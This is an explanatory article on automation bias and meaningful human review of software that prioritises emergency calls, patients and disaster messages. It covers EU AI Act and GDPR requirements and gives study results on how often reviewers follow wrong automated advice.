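# Automation bias and meaningful human review of automated prioritisation in emergency response

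## What does automated prioritisation do in an emergency, and what is left to the human reviewer?

Automated prioritisation uses software to rank or sort emergency calls, patients or public messages by how soon they should get help. It takes over part of triage, the sorting of people by urgency when a service cannot help everyone at once. Dispatchers and nurses have long done triage using judgement and written protocols. Services that add software usually promise that a person will still make the final decision.

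In human review, a person checks an automated ranking or recommendation before or after it takes effect. A promise of human review leaves out what information the software received, how much of it reaches the reviewer, and what happens if the reviewer does nothing, but whether the check can change anything depends on these details.

The form of the output also matters. An alert appears on the screen only for some cases. A score is a number, such as an estimated probability of cardiac arrest, and somebody has to choose the threshold for acting on it. A category puts each case into one of a few levels, so two patients in the same level look alike even if one only just missed the level above. An ordered queue ranks every case against every other, so a patient whose condition hasn't changed can move down it because new cases have come in.

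### An emergency call

When a man in the United States dials 911 because his wife has collapsed, he may have to wait if every call taker is busy. Calls are normally answered in order of arrival. The call taker asks where he is and what has happened, and types the answers into a computer-aided dispatch system, the program that holds the centre's open incidents. According to *From 911 to Hospital*, a study of US ambulance work by Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), dispatch then passes preliminary details to an ambulance crew by radio and through a terminal in the vehicle, and the crew forms a first picture of the scene on the way. An error in the first minute can therefore affect how soon a crew leaves and what it expects to find.

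Software can start handling an emergency call before a person answers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) describes voice assistants and chatbots that handle large numbers of calls, help to prioritise them and direct some callers to other services. A fact sheet from NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, describes systems that work during the conversation, turning speech into text, translating it and picking out urgent keywords. Other programs analyse the audio and raise an alert when a call resembles a cardiac arrest. Some propose a priority code based on what the call taker has typed.

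In the case of the collapsed woman, the call taker might see a running transcript with "not breathing" highlighted, beside an alert or a suggested code. The call taker also hears the man and can notice what he fails to answer. She decides what to ask next, which priority to enter and whether to start talking him through chest compressions. Unlike a plain transcript, a highlighted one ranks information a little, because it draws her eye to some words and away from the rest, so one product can be partly a typing aid and partly a prioritisation tool.

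### A patient at the emergency department

Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, surveyed 162 triage nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals that were piloting the same system for sorting patients on arrival. They report that the software automatically takes the patient's vital signs from the hospital's information system and analyses the text of the chief complaint, which is the patient's main reason for coming. From these it recommends a category, from Level I to Level IV, with some supporting information. The nurse can accept, question or override the recommendation, and remains responsible for the final level. Doctors do not routinely take part until after triage.

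Suppose a sixty-year-old woman arrives with jaw pain and nausea. The software receives her pulse, blood pressure and a brief description of her symptoms, and assigns her Level III. The nurse can see that she is grey and sweating, which together with the jaw pain could mean a heart attack. If her colour and sweating were not in the record, the software could not have taken them into account, and the nurse's observation is the only chance to move her to a higher priority.

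The software can also judge a patient better than the nurse does. A young man who jokes with the staff may have a combination of pulse, temperature and breathing rate that fits an early, dangerous infection. His manner can reassure a tired nurse, while a program that weighs every reading the same way each time may rank him correctly. If reviewers always replaced the software's level with the nurse's first impression, they would give this patient too low a priority.

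### A flood of messages after a disaster

After a large flood or earthquake, people also send short written requests for help by text message, web form and social media, sometimes with a photograph or a location. The software typically starts by discarding messages unrelated to the disaster and grouping those that seem to report the same event. It then labels each remaining message by type of need and urgency, and places it on a map if it can find an address. The coordinator sees the messages on a map or in a list with the most urgent at the top, and decides which to verify, whom to phone back and which cases to hand to a rescue team.

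Imagine that one message among 20,000 reads "water on the stairs now, my grandmother can't walk". A person who spent ten seconds on each message would need more than 55 hours to read them all, so without software most would go unread for days, or someone would read them in an arbitrary order. In the hospital, the woman with jaw pain is sitting in front of a nurse whatever level the software gives her, but if the message about the grandmother lands at position 14,000, or the first filter discards it as irrelevant, the coordinator may never learn that it exists.

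### Where the reviewer stands

"A human makes the final decision" can describe several different jobs. A reviewer who decides with advice makes the judgement herself, using the software's output as one piece of evidence. The Shanghai nurses are supposed to work this way. Seattle's fire department also used AI alongside its staff to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without public disclosure, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

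A reviewer who approves before action receives a decision the software has already prepared, and nothing happens until she confirms it. On the screen this can look identical to deciding with advice, where she forms her own view of the patient before looking at the recommended level. A busy shift can turn deciding with advice into approving without anyone changing the software or the rules.

In monitoring with power to stop, the software acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The action goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it, even if the supervisor is looking elsewhere. Hou and colleagues point to a known weakness of this arrangement, the "out-of-the-loop" problem. People who watch an automated system notice its failures more slowly than people doing the task themselves, because their attention drifts.

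Auditing afterwards means checking records of what the software did. An auditor can take her time and look at hundreds of cases together, which may reveal a pattern that no single call would show. She can get the rule changed for future callers, but usually too late to help the people whose records she checked.

One service can use several of these arrangements at once, and a ranked list creates this mix even if nobody planned it. The disaster coordinator approves action on the messages at the top. The only review of messages near the bottom may be an audit weeks later.

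### Two sets of errors

Both the software's ranking and the reviewer's judgement of that ranking can be wrong. Undertriage, ranking a case as less urgent than it is, harms the patient who waits. Overtriage, ranking a case as more urgent than it is, gives an ambulance or treatment room to someone who could have waited and harms whoever needed it next. If a service ranked every case as urgent to avoid undertriage, the ranking would no longer help it decide whom to treat first.

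Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows automated advice that is wrong, as the nurse would if she accepted Level III for the woman with jaw pain. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a call taker might skip their usual question about breathing because no alert appeared.

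The opposite failure is under-reliance, ignoring automated advice that is right, and it is just as dangerous for the patient. A call taker who has learned to dismiss cardiac arrest alerts because most are false may also dismiss a true one.

A wrong decision made with software is not always caused by automation bias, because the nurse might have chosen Level III without any advice. Frequent agreement with the software also doesn't prove that she has stopped thinking, since a careful reviewer will agree with a good system most of the time. To judge whether the software swayed her, an evaluator needs to know what she would have decided alone.

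### Measuring the software

Three measures describe how well a system separates urgent cases from the rest. Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly urgent. The counts below are invented and represent a day with 1,000 calls.

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
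|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is 855 out of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is 40 out of 135, or about 30%, so more than two-thirds of the flagged calls are false alarms. The ten undertriaged calls are among the 865 that the system did not flag, about one in 87, and a reviewer who opens only flagged calls will find none of them.

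Positive predictive value depends on how common urgent cases are, which the other two measures do not show. If *p* is the share of all cases that are truly urgent, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

In the table, 5% of cases are urgent (*p* = 5%) and the positive predictive value is 30%. If 20% of cases were urgent, the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a positive predictive value of 67%. A tool that produces mostly true alarms at a hospital entrance can therefore produce mostly false ones on a general phone line.

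Overall accuracy, the share of all calls that the system gets right, is a poor guide here. The system in the table gets 89.5% of calls right, but a program that never flagged anything would get 95% right and miss every urgent caller.

### How widely services use such tools

Many emergency call centres were trying AI at the end of 2026, though mostly for tasks other than ranking emergencies. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in early December that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. A day later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) gave a higher figure and named the same three priority uses. It drew on research by APCO International,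 an association for emergency communications staff, and RapidSOS, a company that sells technology to them. The two reports probably describe the same survey, with "exploring" covering more centres than "evaluating". Neither figure measures how many centres let software rank emergency calls.

An older survey, from 2025, comes closer to such a count. NENA, another professional association, and the software company Carbyne surveyed 1,379 public safety professionals. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reports that, among centres that had already adopted AI, 25% used live transcription, 19% used translation, and 10% were piloting automated call triage, virtual assistants or both. Since 42% of all the centres surveyed had no AI yet but wanted it, at most 58% were users, and the pilots come to no more than about 6% of the total. (This 42% is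 unrelated to the earlier 42%, which measures nearly the opposite.) Both surveys had a vendor as a partner, and the 2025 numbers may well have grown since.

Non-emergency lines have adopted AI faster. *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (CBS News, 2026) reported that an AI call taker in Lake County, Indiana, handled more than 35,000 calls within months. *Celebrating the Professionals Who Answer the Call* (Roth, 2026), a message from a US Commerce Department official, described AI tools that help triage non-emergency calls in Fairfax County, Virginia. Mistakes on these lines usually do less harm, but some people ring the non-emergency number in a real emergency, and a system that answers it has to identify those calls.

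Adoption is at an earlier stage in other parts of emergency care. Hou and colleagues judged in 2026 that AI use in ambulance services remained limited, and the Shanghai hospitals were still pilot sites when Jiang and colleagues surveyed their nurses in mid-2025.

### New Orleans, where the software goes first

In August 2026 the Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs New Orleans' emergency line, confirmed that an AI voice agent had been answering some 911 calls since autumn 2023. It was rebutting a newspaper story that AI would answer 911 calls instead of a human. The newspaper has since corrected the story, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026).

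OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) explains that the agent takes a call only when a car crash has already been reported, responders know of it, all operators are busy, and the new call comes from within 200 metres of the crash. The agent asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. A caller who answers "yes" hears that the service knows about the crash, and that they may hang up unless they were involved or have more to report. The centre keeps the recording, and its compliance team audits how the agent handles calls.

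The agent never scores anyone's injuries, but it still prioritises, because removing repeat reports moves every other caller forward. The technology chief of Carbyne, which built the agent, told the *Times-Picayune* that a rush-hour crash could bring in hundreds of calls, in an article carried by Government Technology as *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*. Someone calling about a heart attack went to the back of that queue. The district's director, Karl Fasold, estimated that the agent saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day, at an agency about 40% short of full staffing. These figures come from the operator and the vendor, but the problem is clear. Without the agent, callers often wait for an answer, and no human reviews their calls in the meantime.

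No employee has to approve the agent's handling of a "yes" before the caller hangs up. Staff audit those calls afterwards, so only the caller can correct the agent during the call, and the caller may not realise this. Government Technology reported that the district does not explicitly tell callers they are speaking to an AI system, though the voice is obviously not human. Relying on the caller works well when the emergency has nothing to do with the crash, because the caller will say so. It works less well for a witness who truthfully answers "yes" and hangs up without mentioning a second car in the canal, assuming that the responders already know. An auditor with the recording can find a misheard answer but will struggle to find a fact that the caller never mentioned.

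The agent has also taken calls about an emergency far outside its task. On New Year's Day 2025, a man drove a truck into the crowd on Bourbon Street. Fasold told the newspaper that the agent answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a human, and that the centre had the attack recorded as a hit-and-run for roughly 20 seconds. A human call taker who heard that a truck had hit people might have recorded the same thing. It is harder to explain why the agent received those calls at all, if it takes only repeat calls about a known crash while every operator is busy. Another crash may have been open nearby, or the rule may have been broader in practice. In the newspaper's account, every caller near a live crash goes straight to the agent, with no mention of busy operators.

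## What must be true for a human review to count as meaningful?

A review is meaningful if the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change wrong results, and does change them. A caller who is supposed to correct New Orleans' voice agent does not meet this standard, because he can speak up but cannot see what the agent has concluded.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the decisions, and effective when it has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm. It takes four necessary conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: a way to intervene, relevant information, freedom to override, and intentions that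 suit the role. The EDPS treats time and expertise separately, as things to arrange for the reviewer. In emergency work they should count equally with the other four, because a reviewer can lack both on an understaffed night.

### Six conditions

The emergency examples here are invented, and in each of them the reviewer lacks only one thing.

A reviewer needs the evidence behind a ranking as well as the ranking itself. Suppose a clinician in an ambulance control room checks calls that software has given a low priority. Her screen shows "fall, conscious, priority 4". The caller also said that his father hit his head and takes blood thinners, which raise the risk of bleeding in the brain, but she cannot open the recording. She can judge only whether priority 4 suits a typical fall. An explanation such as "low priority because the patient is conscious" wouldn't help her, since it leaves out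 the head injury and the blood thinners, and it might even do harm. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easy explanation.

A competent reviewer knows both the work and the software. A hospital might ask a receptionist to confirm the software's triage levels at night. He can see the whole record, including a three-week-old baby's temperature of 35.5°C, and he approves a low urgency level because the baby has no fever. A triage nurse would know that a low temperature in a newborn can be a sign of serious infection. But she could also make a mistake if she didn't know that the software treats a missing blood pressure reading as normal.

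The time a reviewer has for each case depends on how many cases she gets. Suppose a coordinator in a flood can find out whether a message is urgent by phoning the sender, which takes four minutes. She could check 15 messages an hour this way. If the software sends her 400 an hour to approve, she has nine seconds for each, which is too short for a call and leaves her little chance to use her skill.

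A reviewer may lack the authority to change a priority even when the screen has an override button. For example, a dispatcher might hear slurred speech and suspect a stroke when the software has coded the call as drunkenness, but only the duty manager can confirm a higher priority, and he has told staff to stop asking. A rule can also discourage overrides without forbidding them, if it puts every unnecessary upgrade on the dispatcher's record but no error she makes by following the software. Poland's job centres had a similar problem between 2014 and 2019, when a program sorted unemployed people into three groups. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above.

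A reviewer can also have the power to correct a ranking but no reason to use it. A clinician might have ample time to listen to each recording and face no penalty for overrides, but earn a bonus for every case she clears. Overrides would slow her down, so she approves each case in seconds. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent out automated welfare debt notices from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, their targets rewarded volume, and many processed notices without a proper review. The pressure needn't involve money. The EDPS also describes experiments in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Staff in an ambulance service short of vehicles may similarly come to judge decisions by whether they keep an ambulance free.

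Even when all these conditions are met, a review may not reduce the number of wrong results. Suppose a hospital's triage nurses are skilled, well informed, unhurried, free to override the software and keen to get it right. In one month the software ranks 40 patients too low. The nurses move ten of them up, but they also move down ten others whose level was correct. The hospital still has 40 undertriaged patients, as many as it would have had without the nurses' review. Nobody on the ward would notice, because each change seemed sensible at the time. To detect the problem, someone has to compare the software's levels and the nurses' levels with what turned out to be wrong with each patient.

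### Why a low override rate proves nothing

The override rate, the share of automated results that reviewers change, is easy to collect but also easy to misread. The EDPS mentions an external audit that found police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. This figure alone doesn't show whether the officers had stopped thinking for themselves or the system was right about 95% of the time.

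The invented table below shows three services that each handle 1,000 cases and override 50 of them.

| Service | Wrong results from the software | Wrong results put right | Right results made wrong | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

All three services report an override rate of 5%, but service A's reviewers are perfect, service B's miss three-quarters of the errors, and service C would do better without any reviewers.

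Let *e* be the share of the software's results that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong results that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of right results that they change. If every change to a wrong result puts it right, then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The software's error rate (*e*), the share of its errors that reviewers correct (*c*) and the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly override (*f*) cannot all be worked out from one number. The review reduces the total number of errors only if *e* × *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *f*. When the software is usually right, *e* is small, so even a low rate of needless overrides can add more errors than the review corrects. A service may still accept this if the needless overrides only send a few ambulances too early and the good ones save lives, but it needs to know all three rates first.

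### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which remain legal. It divides those duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. A software company would usually be the provider and an ambulance service the deployer.

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also help the reviewer stay alert to the risk of trusting the output too much or without thinking, which the article calls automation bias. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". A stricter rule requires two people to confirm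 a result separately, but it covers only remote biometric identification.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and the Act does not mention under-reliance. They suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human error to a shift of power towards machines, and warn that providers could respond by encouraging reviewers to reject too many of the system's outputs.

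Article 26(2) separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Together, the two articles cover competence and authority well and evidence fairly well. Neither mentions time, though "support" could include it, and neither mentions pay, targets or anything else that might discourage a reviewer from looking closely.

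### Which emergency tools count as high-risk

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include, under point 5(d), AI systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, set dispatch priorities, or triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) add worked examples. The Commission invited comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

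Under the draft, a promise that a person will decide doesn't take a tool out of the high-risk category. Software that alerts a call taker to a life-threatening call in the queue is high-risk even though the call taker decides whether to answer it first. An assistant that listens for signs of a medical emergency during a call is also high-risk.

The Commission considers that a program that only transcribes a call and picks out relevant keywords does not evaluate or classify the call, so it falls outside point 5(d). The distinction is fine, because highlighting "not breathing" directs a call taker's attention much as an alert does. The legal difference depends on what the provider says the tool is for.

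Under the draft, emergency communication can include text messages and video, but software that monitors social media for trending topics falls outside point 5(d). A program that ranks individual pleas for rescue after a disaster so that a coordinator can send boats would probably fall under point 5(d), since it sets priorities for dispatch.

Some tools fall within point 5(d) but are exempt from the high-risk rules because they perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. One of the Commission's examples is a system that interprets wildfire or flood data to help decide where to place firefighters in advance. It qualifies for the exception because human analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm the priorities. This reasoning is circular, because the expected human review exempts the system from the rules meant to make human review work. Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise the exception,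 because providers assess for themselves whether they qualify and because a tool meant only to support a decision can still sway it through automation bias.

### When these duties apply

No emergency service has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26(2) yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment proposed in 2025 and adopted in July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. This later date may apply to triage software that legally counts as a medical device, so similar programs in neighbouring hospitals could have different deadlines. The amendment attributes the delay to late technical standards and late appointment of national authorities.

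If a provider sold a system before the relevant start date, the Act applies to that system and later copies of the same model only once the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A public ambulance service that buys call-ranking software in early 2027 may therefore use it for more than three years before Article 14 applies, and a private hospital with an unchanged triage program may never have to comply.

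In the meantime, a general duty on staff AI literacy has applied since February 2025, but the amendment weakened it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a sufficient level. The law firm adds that deployers of high-risk systems will still have more specific duties under Article 26(2).

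### When a human decision legally counts as automated

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as where national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. Whether an ambulance comes now or in two hours is surely a significant effect, so whether Article 22 applies to automated ambulance prioritisation depends largely on how much human involvement is enough for a decision not to be "solely" automated.

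European data protection authorities said in joint guidelines in 2018 that token involvement does not count as meaningful human review. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A clinician who sees only "fall, conscious, priority 4" would struggle to meet that standard.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, about a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. Bank staff formally decided on each loan. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, a decision counts as automated if it rested decisively on the automated score, even if the person responsible had real power to depart from it. They conclude that an organisation could satisfy Articles 14 and 26(2) of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

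It is uncertain how far a ruling on credit applies to triage. Even if it does apply, meeting its test would not show that the review helps patients. Dispatchers who nearly always follow an excellent system may be making automated decisions in the legal sense even though callers get the right ambulance, while dispatchers who often overrule it for bad reasons would look independent. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out how hard it is for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision. The EDPS, which says it is not interpreting the law, recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations take the cautious approach of treating the system as if it were acting alone and adding safeguards accordingly.

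### Can people do the job the law gives them?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly cannot provide the protection that oversight policies assume, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He adds that the policies also do harm, because they make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and let agencies and vendors blame the human reviewer. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before adopting it.

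Much depends on the first step, and therefore on how large automation bias is in practice. The second step is most persuasive where a system is safe only if somebody corrects it. If a call-ranking program would save lives even without review, an ineffective reviewer wastes money and gives false comfort, but adopting the program was still a good decision. But if the program misses one stroke in five and the service says its dispatchers will catch those cases, the review justified the purchase, and patients suffer if it fails. It is also fair to compare the program with what happened before, which may have been a tired nurse's guess or an unanswered phone.

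The EDPS shares much of Green's pessimism about current practice. It lists assumptions that organisations wrongly make, including that a system will hand unusual cases to a human, that a person with the final say is free of the system's influence, that a human and a machine together do better than either alone, and that oversight can make up for a defective system. One of its examples is Babylon Health's symptom checker, used in a British National Health Service programme. According to the EDPS, the health care regulator reported in 2018 that the checker had missed serious conditions such as heart attacks.

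But the EDPS concludes that organisations should improve oversight rather than give up on it. It recommends giving reviewers enough time, protecting them from reprisals, and training them on real examples of the system's failures. Where time allows, reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the system's. The EDPS also suggests a second reviewer for critical decisions and regular external audits of how people use the system. It says these measures do not replace building an accurate system.

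Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether anyone could enforce the law. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely proves bias. If a patient died after a dispatcher accepted a code that was too low, a court would need to know what she would have chosen without the software before it could blame automation bias. An experiment could estimate this for dispatchers in general, but it would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might use time stamps to judge whether a reviewer had paid attention. A log showing 200 approvals at two-second intervals would be fairly strong evidence of inattention.

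Laux and Ruschemeier also think the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to too few parties. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, staffing and training, which also affect the bias. A vendor could add a warning to the manual and claim to have complied, while the call centre doubles the number of calls per dispatcher. They would read Article 26(2) as giving deployers a share of the duty, and Article 14 as requiring measures that make the bias less likely. They want technical standards to refer to current research so that the required measures can change with the evidence.

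Another of their objections is that someone must know the right answer to show that a reviewer went wrong. This has less force in emergency work than in hiring, where people may disagree about what a fair shortlist is, because a hospital can usually establish whether a patient had a stroke. But the hospital won't learn about people who never reached it, and there may be no record of the error when a patient recovers after a long wait.

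### Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A service that doubts whether its reviewers can catch the system's errors can test them. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two approaches. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether staff have had training, whether someone has told them about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This costs little, but a service can pass even if its reviewers catch nothing. In an empirical test, reviewers would supervise the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed wrong outputs, stepped in when necessary and overrode the system correctly.

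The second method measures what matters, but Langer and colleagues acknowledge its drawbacks. It needs people trained in running experiments, and often several studies. Results from one workplace may not hold in another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest combining the two methods, using experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer. Their position paper proposes tests but doesn't report any. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. Delays in producing standards are one reason the EU postponed the duties.

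An emergency call centre could design a basic test of human review without much difficulty. Suppose it replays 60 old calls whose hospital diagnoses it knows, and deliberately gives ten of them the wrong priority. Its dispatchers correct eight of the ten, but also change four of the 50 correct priorities. If the software is wrong in 5% of live calls and the dispatchers behave the same way, then in every 1,000 calls they will correct 40 errors and introduce 76. The centre may still want the review if most of the 40 are missed emergencies and most of the 76 are needless upgrades, provided it has enough ambulances. Without the test, it would know only that its dispatchers override about 12% of priorities, not how many of those changes are correct.

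Such a test may overstate how well reviewers perform, because they know they are taking part and one call in six contains an error. In live work errors are rarer, and the EDPS notes that vigilance declines when failures seldom appear. Airport security partly addresses this with software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage at unpredictable moments and tells the screener straight away whether she caught them. An emergency service could add invented patients to its live queue in the same way, but each one would take a reviewer's attention from a real patient.

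## How is automation bias measured, how large is it and what causes it?

Ben Green's case against relying on human review depends on how readily people accept wrong advice from a machine. Researchers first described the problem in aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka worked with NASA to study the new mistakes that cockpit computers might cause while preventing others.

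### The flight experiments

In an experiment Skitka reports in *Automation*, 80 students each made eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had a monitoring aid, which displayed a message when something needed a response and recommended which button to press. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the experimenters told these students at the start that the aid was highly reliable but not infallible, and that the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no message for six and recommended the wrong response for another six.

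Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When the aid was wrong, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

Even so, the group with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for the group without it. They gained more from the 88 correct messages than they lost on the 12 failures. But a student who always followed the aid, and did nothing when it gave no message, would have scored 88. Students with both the aid and perfect instruments therefore did better than the aid alone by less than one response in 100.

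Trained pilots make these errors too. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, reports a 55% omission rate from a 1997 aviation study by Mosier and colleagues. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, also tested pilots of computerised aircraft in simulated flights and found that, when explaining their decisions afterwards, the pilots were likely to "remember" cues that had not been there.

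### Measuring how far advice moves people

The simplest measure of automation bias is how often people agree with wrong advice. It is also the most common, according to Romeo and Conti's (2025) review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. However, it counts people who would have made the same mistake without the advice. Researchers can avoid this by asking people for a judgement before showing them the advice.

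Researchers can then count reversals, where a person changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. For example, a nurse might correctly put the woman with jaw pain at Level II, then switch to Level III after seeing that the software recommends it. Goddard considers reversals the clearest measure of automation bias. In four studies of clinicians that she reviewed, they occurred in 6% to 11% of cases.

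These percentages look small partly because they are shares of all cases, including those where the first answer was already wrong. In one of the four studies, by Westbrook and colleagues (2005), clinicians answered 29% of questions correctly before using an information system and 50% afterwards, but they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases. For every 100 questions, they therefore lost seven of their 29 right answers, about a quarter, and corrected 28 wrong ones. The system was well worth having, but an evaluator who looked only at the final 50% would have missed the seven lost answers.

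Counting reversals has several drawbacks. It leaves out people who had no view until the advice gave them one, and people who kept their answer but lost confidence in it. Some people also change their minds on a second look without any advice, so the researcher needs a comparison group that answers twice without advice. A nurse who has already committed to Level II may also defend it more firmly than one who sees the software's level first, as happens in many real systems.

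For numerical estimates, researchers use weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose a coordinator estimates that 40 people are stranded in a flooded school. The software's estimate is 60, and she revises hers to 50. Her weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway towards the software's estimate. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 40 and 1 if she had adopted 60.

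The formula doesn't take the correct answer into account. If 58 people are in the school, she should have raised her estimate further, but if there are 42, the advice turned a good estimate into a poor one. A group average can also mislead, since 0.5 may mean that everyone compromised or that half ignored the software and half copied it. When the advice matches the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and gives no result, even though the agreement may have made her much more confident. The formula also doesn't show whether the new estimate changed her decision. If she sends a second boat for more than 45 people, moving from 40 to 50 changes what she does, but if her threshold is 55 it does not. The measure works poorly for triage levels because a nurse can't stop halfway between Level III and Level II.

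Neither measure works well for omission errors. When the system flags nothing, the reviewer has no figure to move towards, and asking for a first judgement would make her look at a case she might otherwise have overlooked. Researchers instead need cases with known answers, including some that the system fails to flag, and a comparison with how people handle the same cases without the system. Skitka's comparison of 2.44 with 0.18 uses this method.

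An eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers used a similar design. Sánchez's review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), reports that on cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% with the AI. The researchers deliberately included many such cases, so the result doesn't show how often readers would miss cancers this way in a clinic.

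### How large is the effect?

A widely quoted figure is that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Some papers credit it to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, but it comes from Goddard's systematic review, which pooled four health care studies. Three were about reading electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses checked drug orders for children, some handwritten and some from a computerised ordering system.

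Clinicians made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%) when they had the computer's wrong output and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it, a difference of about 12 percentage points. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so an effect is fairly certain, even though the results of two of the four studies were consistent with no effect on their own. Blaming automation bias for every wrong decision in the first group would overstate its effect more than fourfold, because clinicians would have made most of those mistakes anyway.

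The average also doesn't show how the mistakes differ in their consequences. In one of the ECG studies (Southern, 2009), 17 of 56 junior doctors who saw a wrong computer reading recommended urgent treatment to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who saw no reading.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect. As Sánchez describes their experiment, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

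| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
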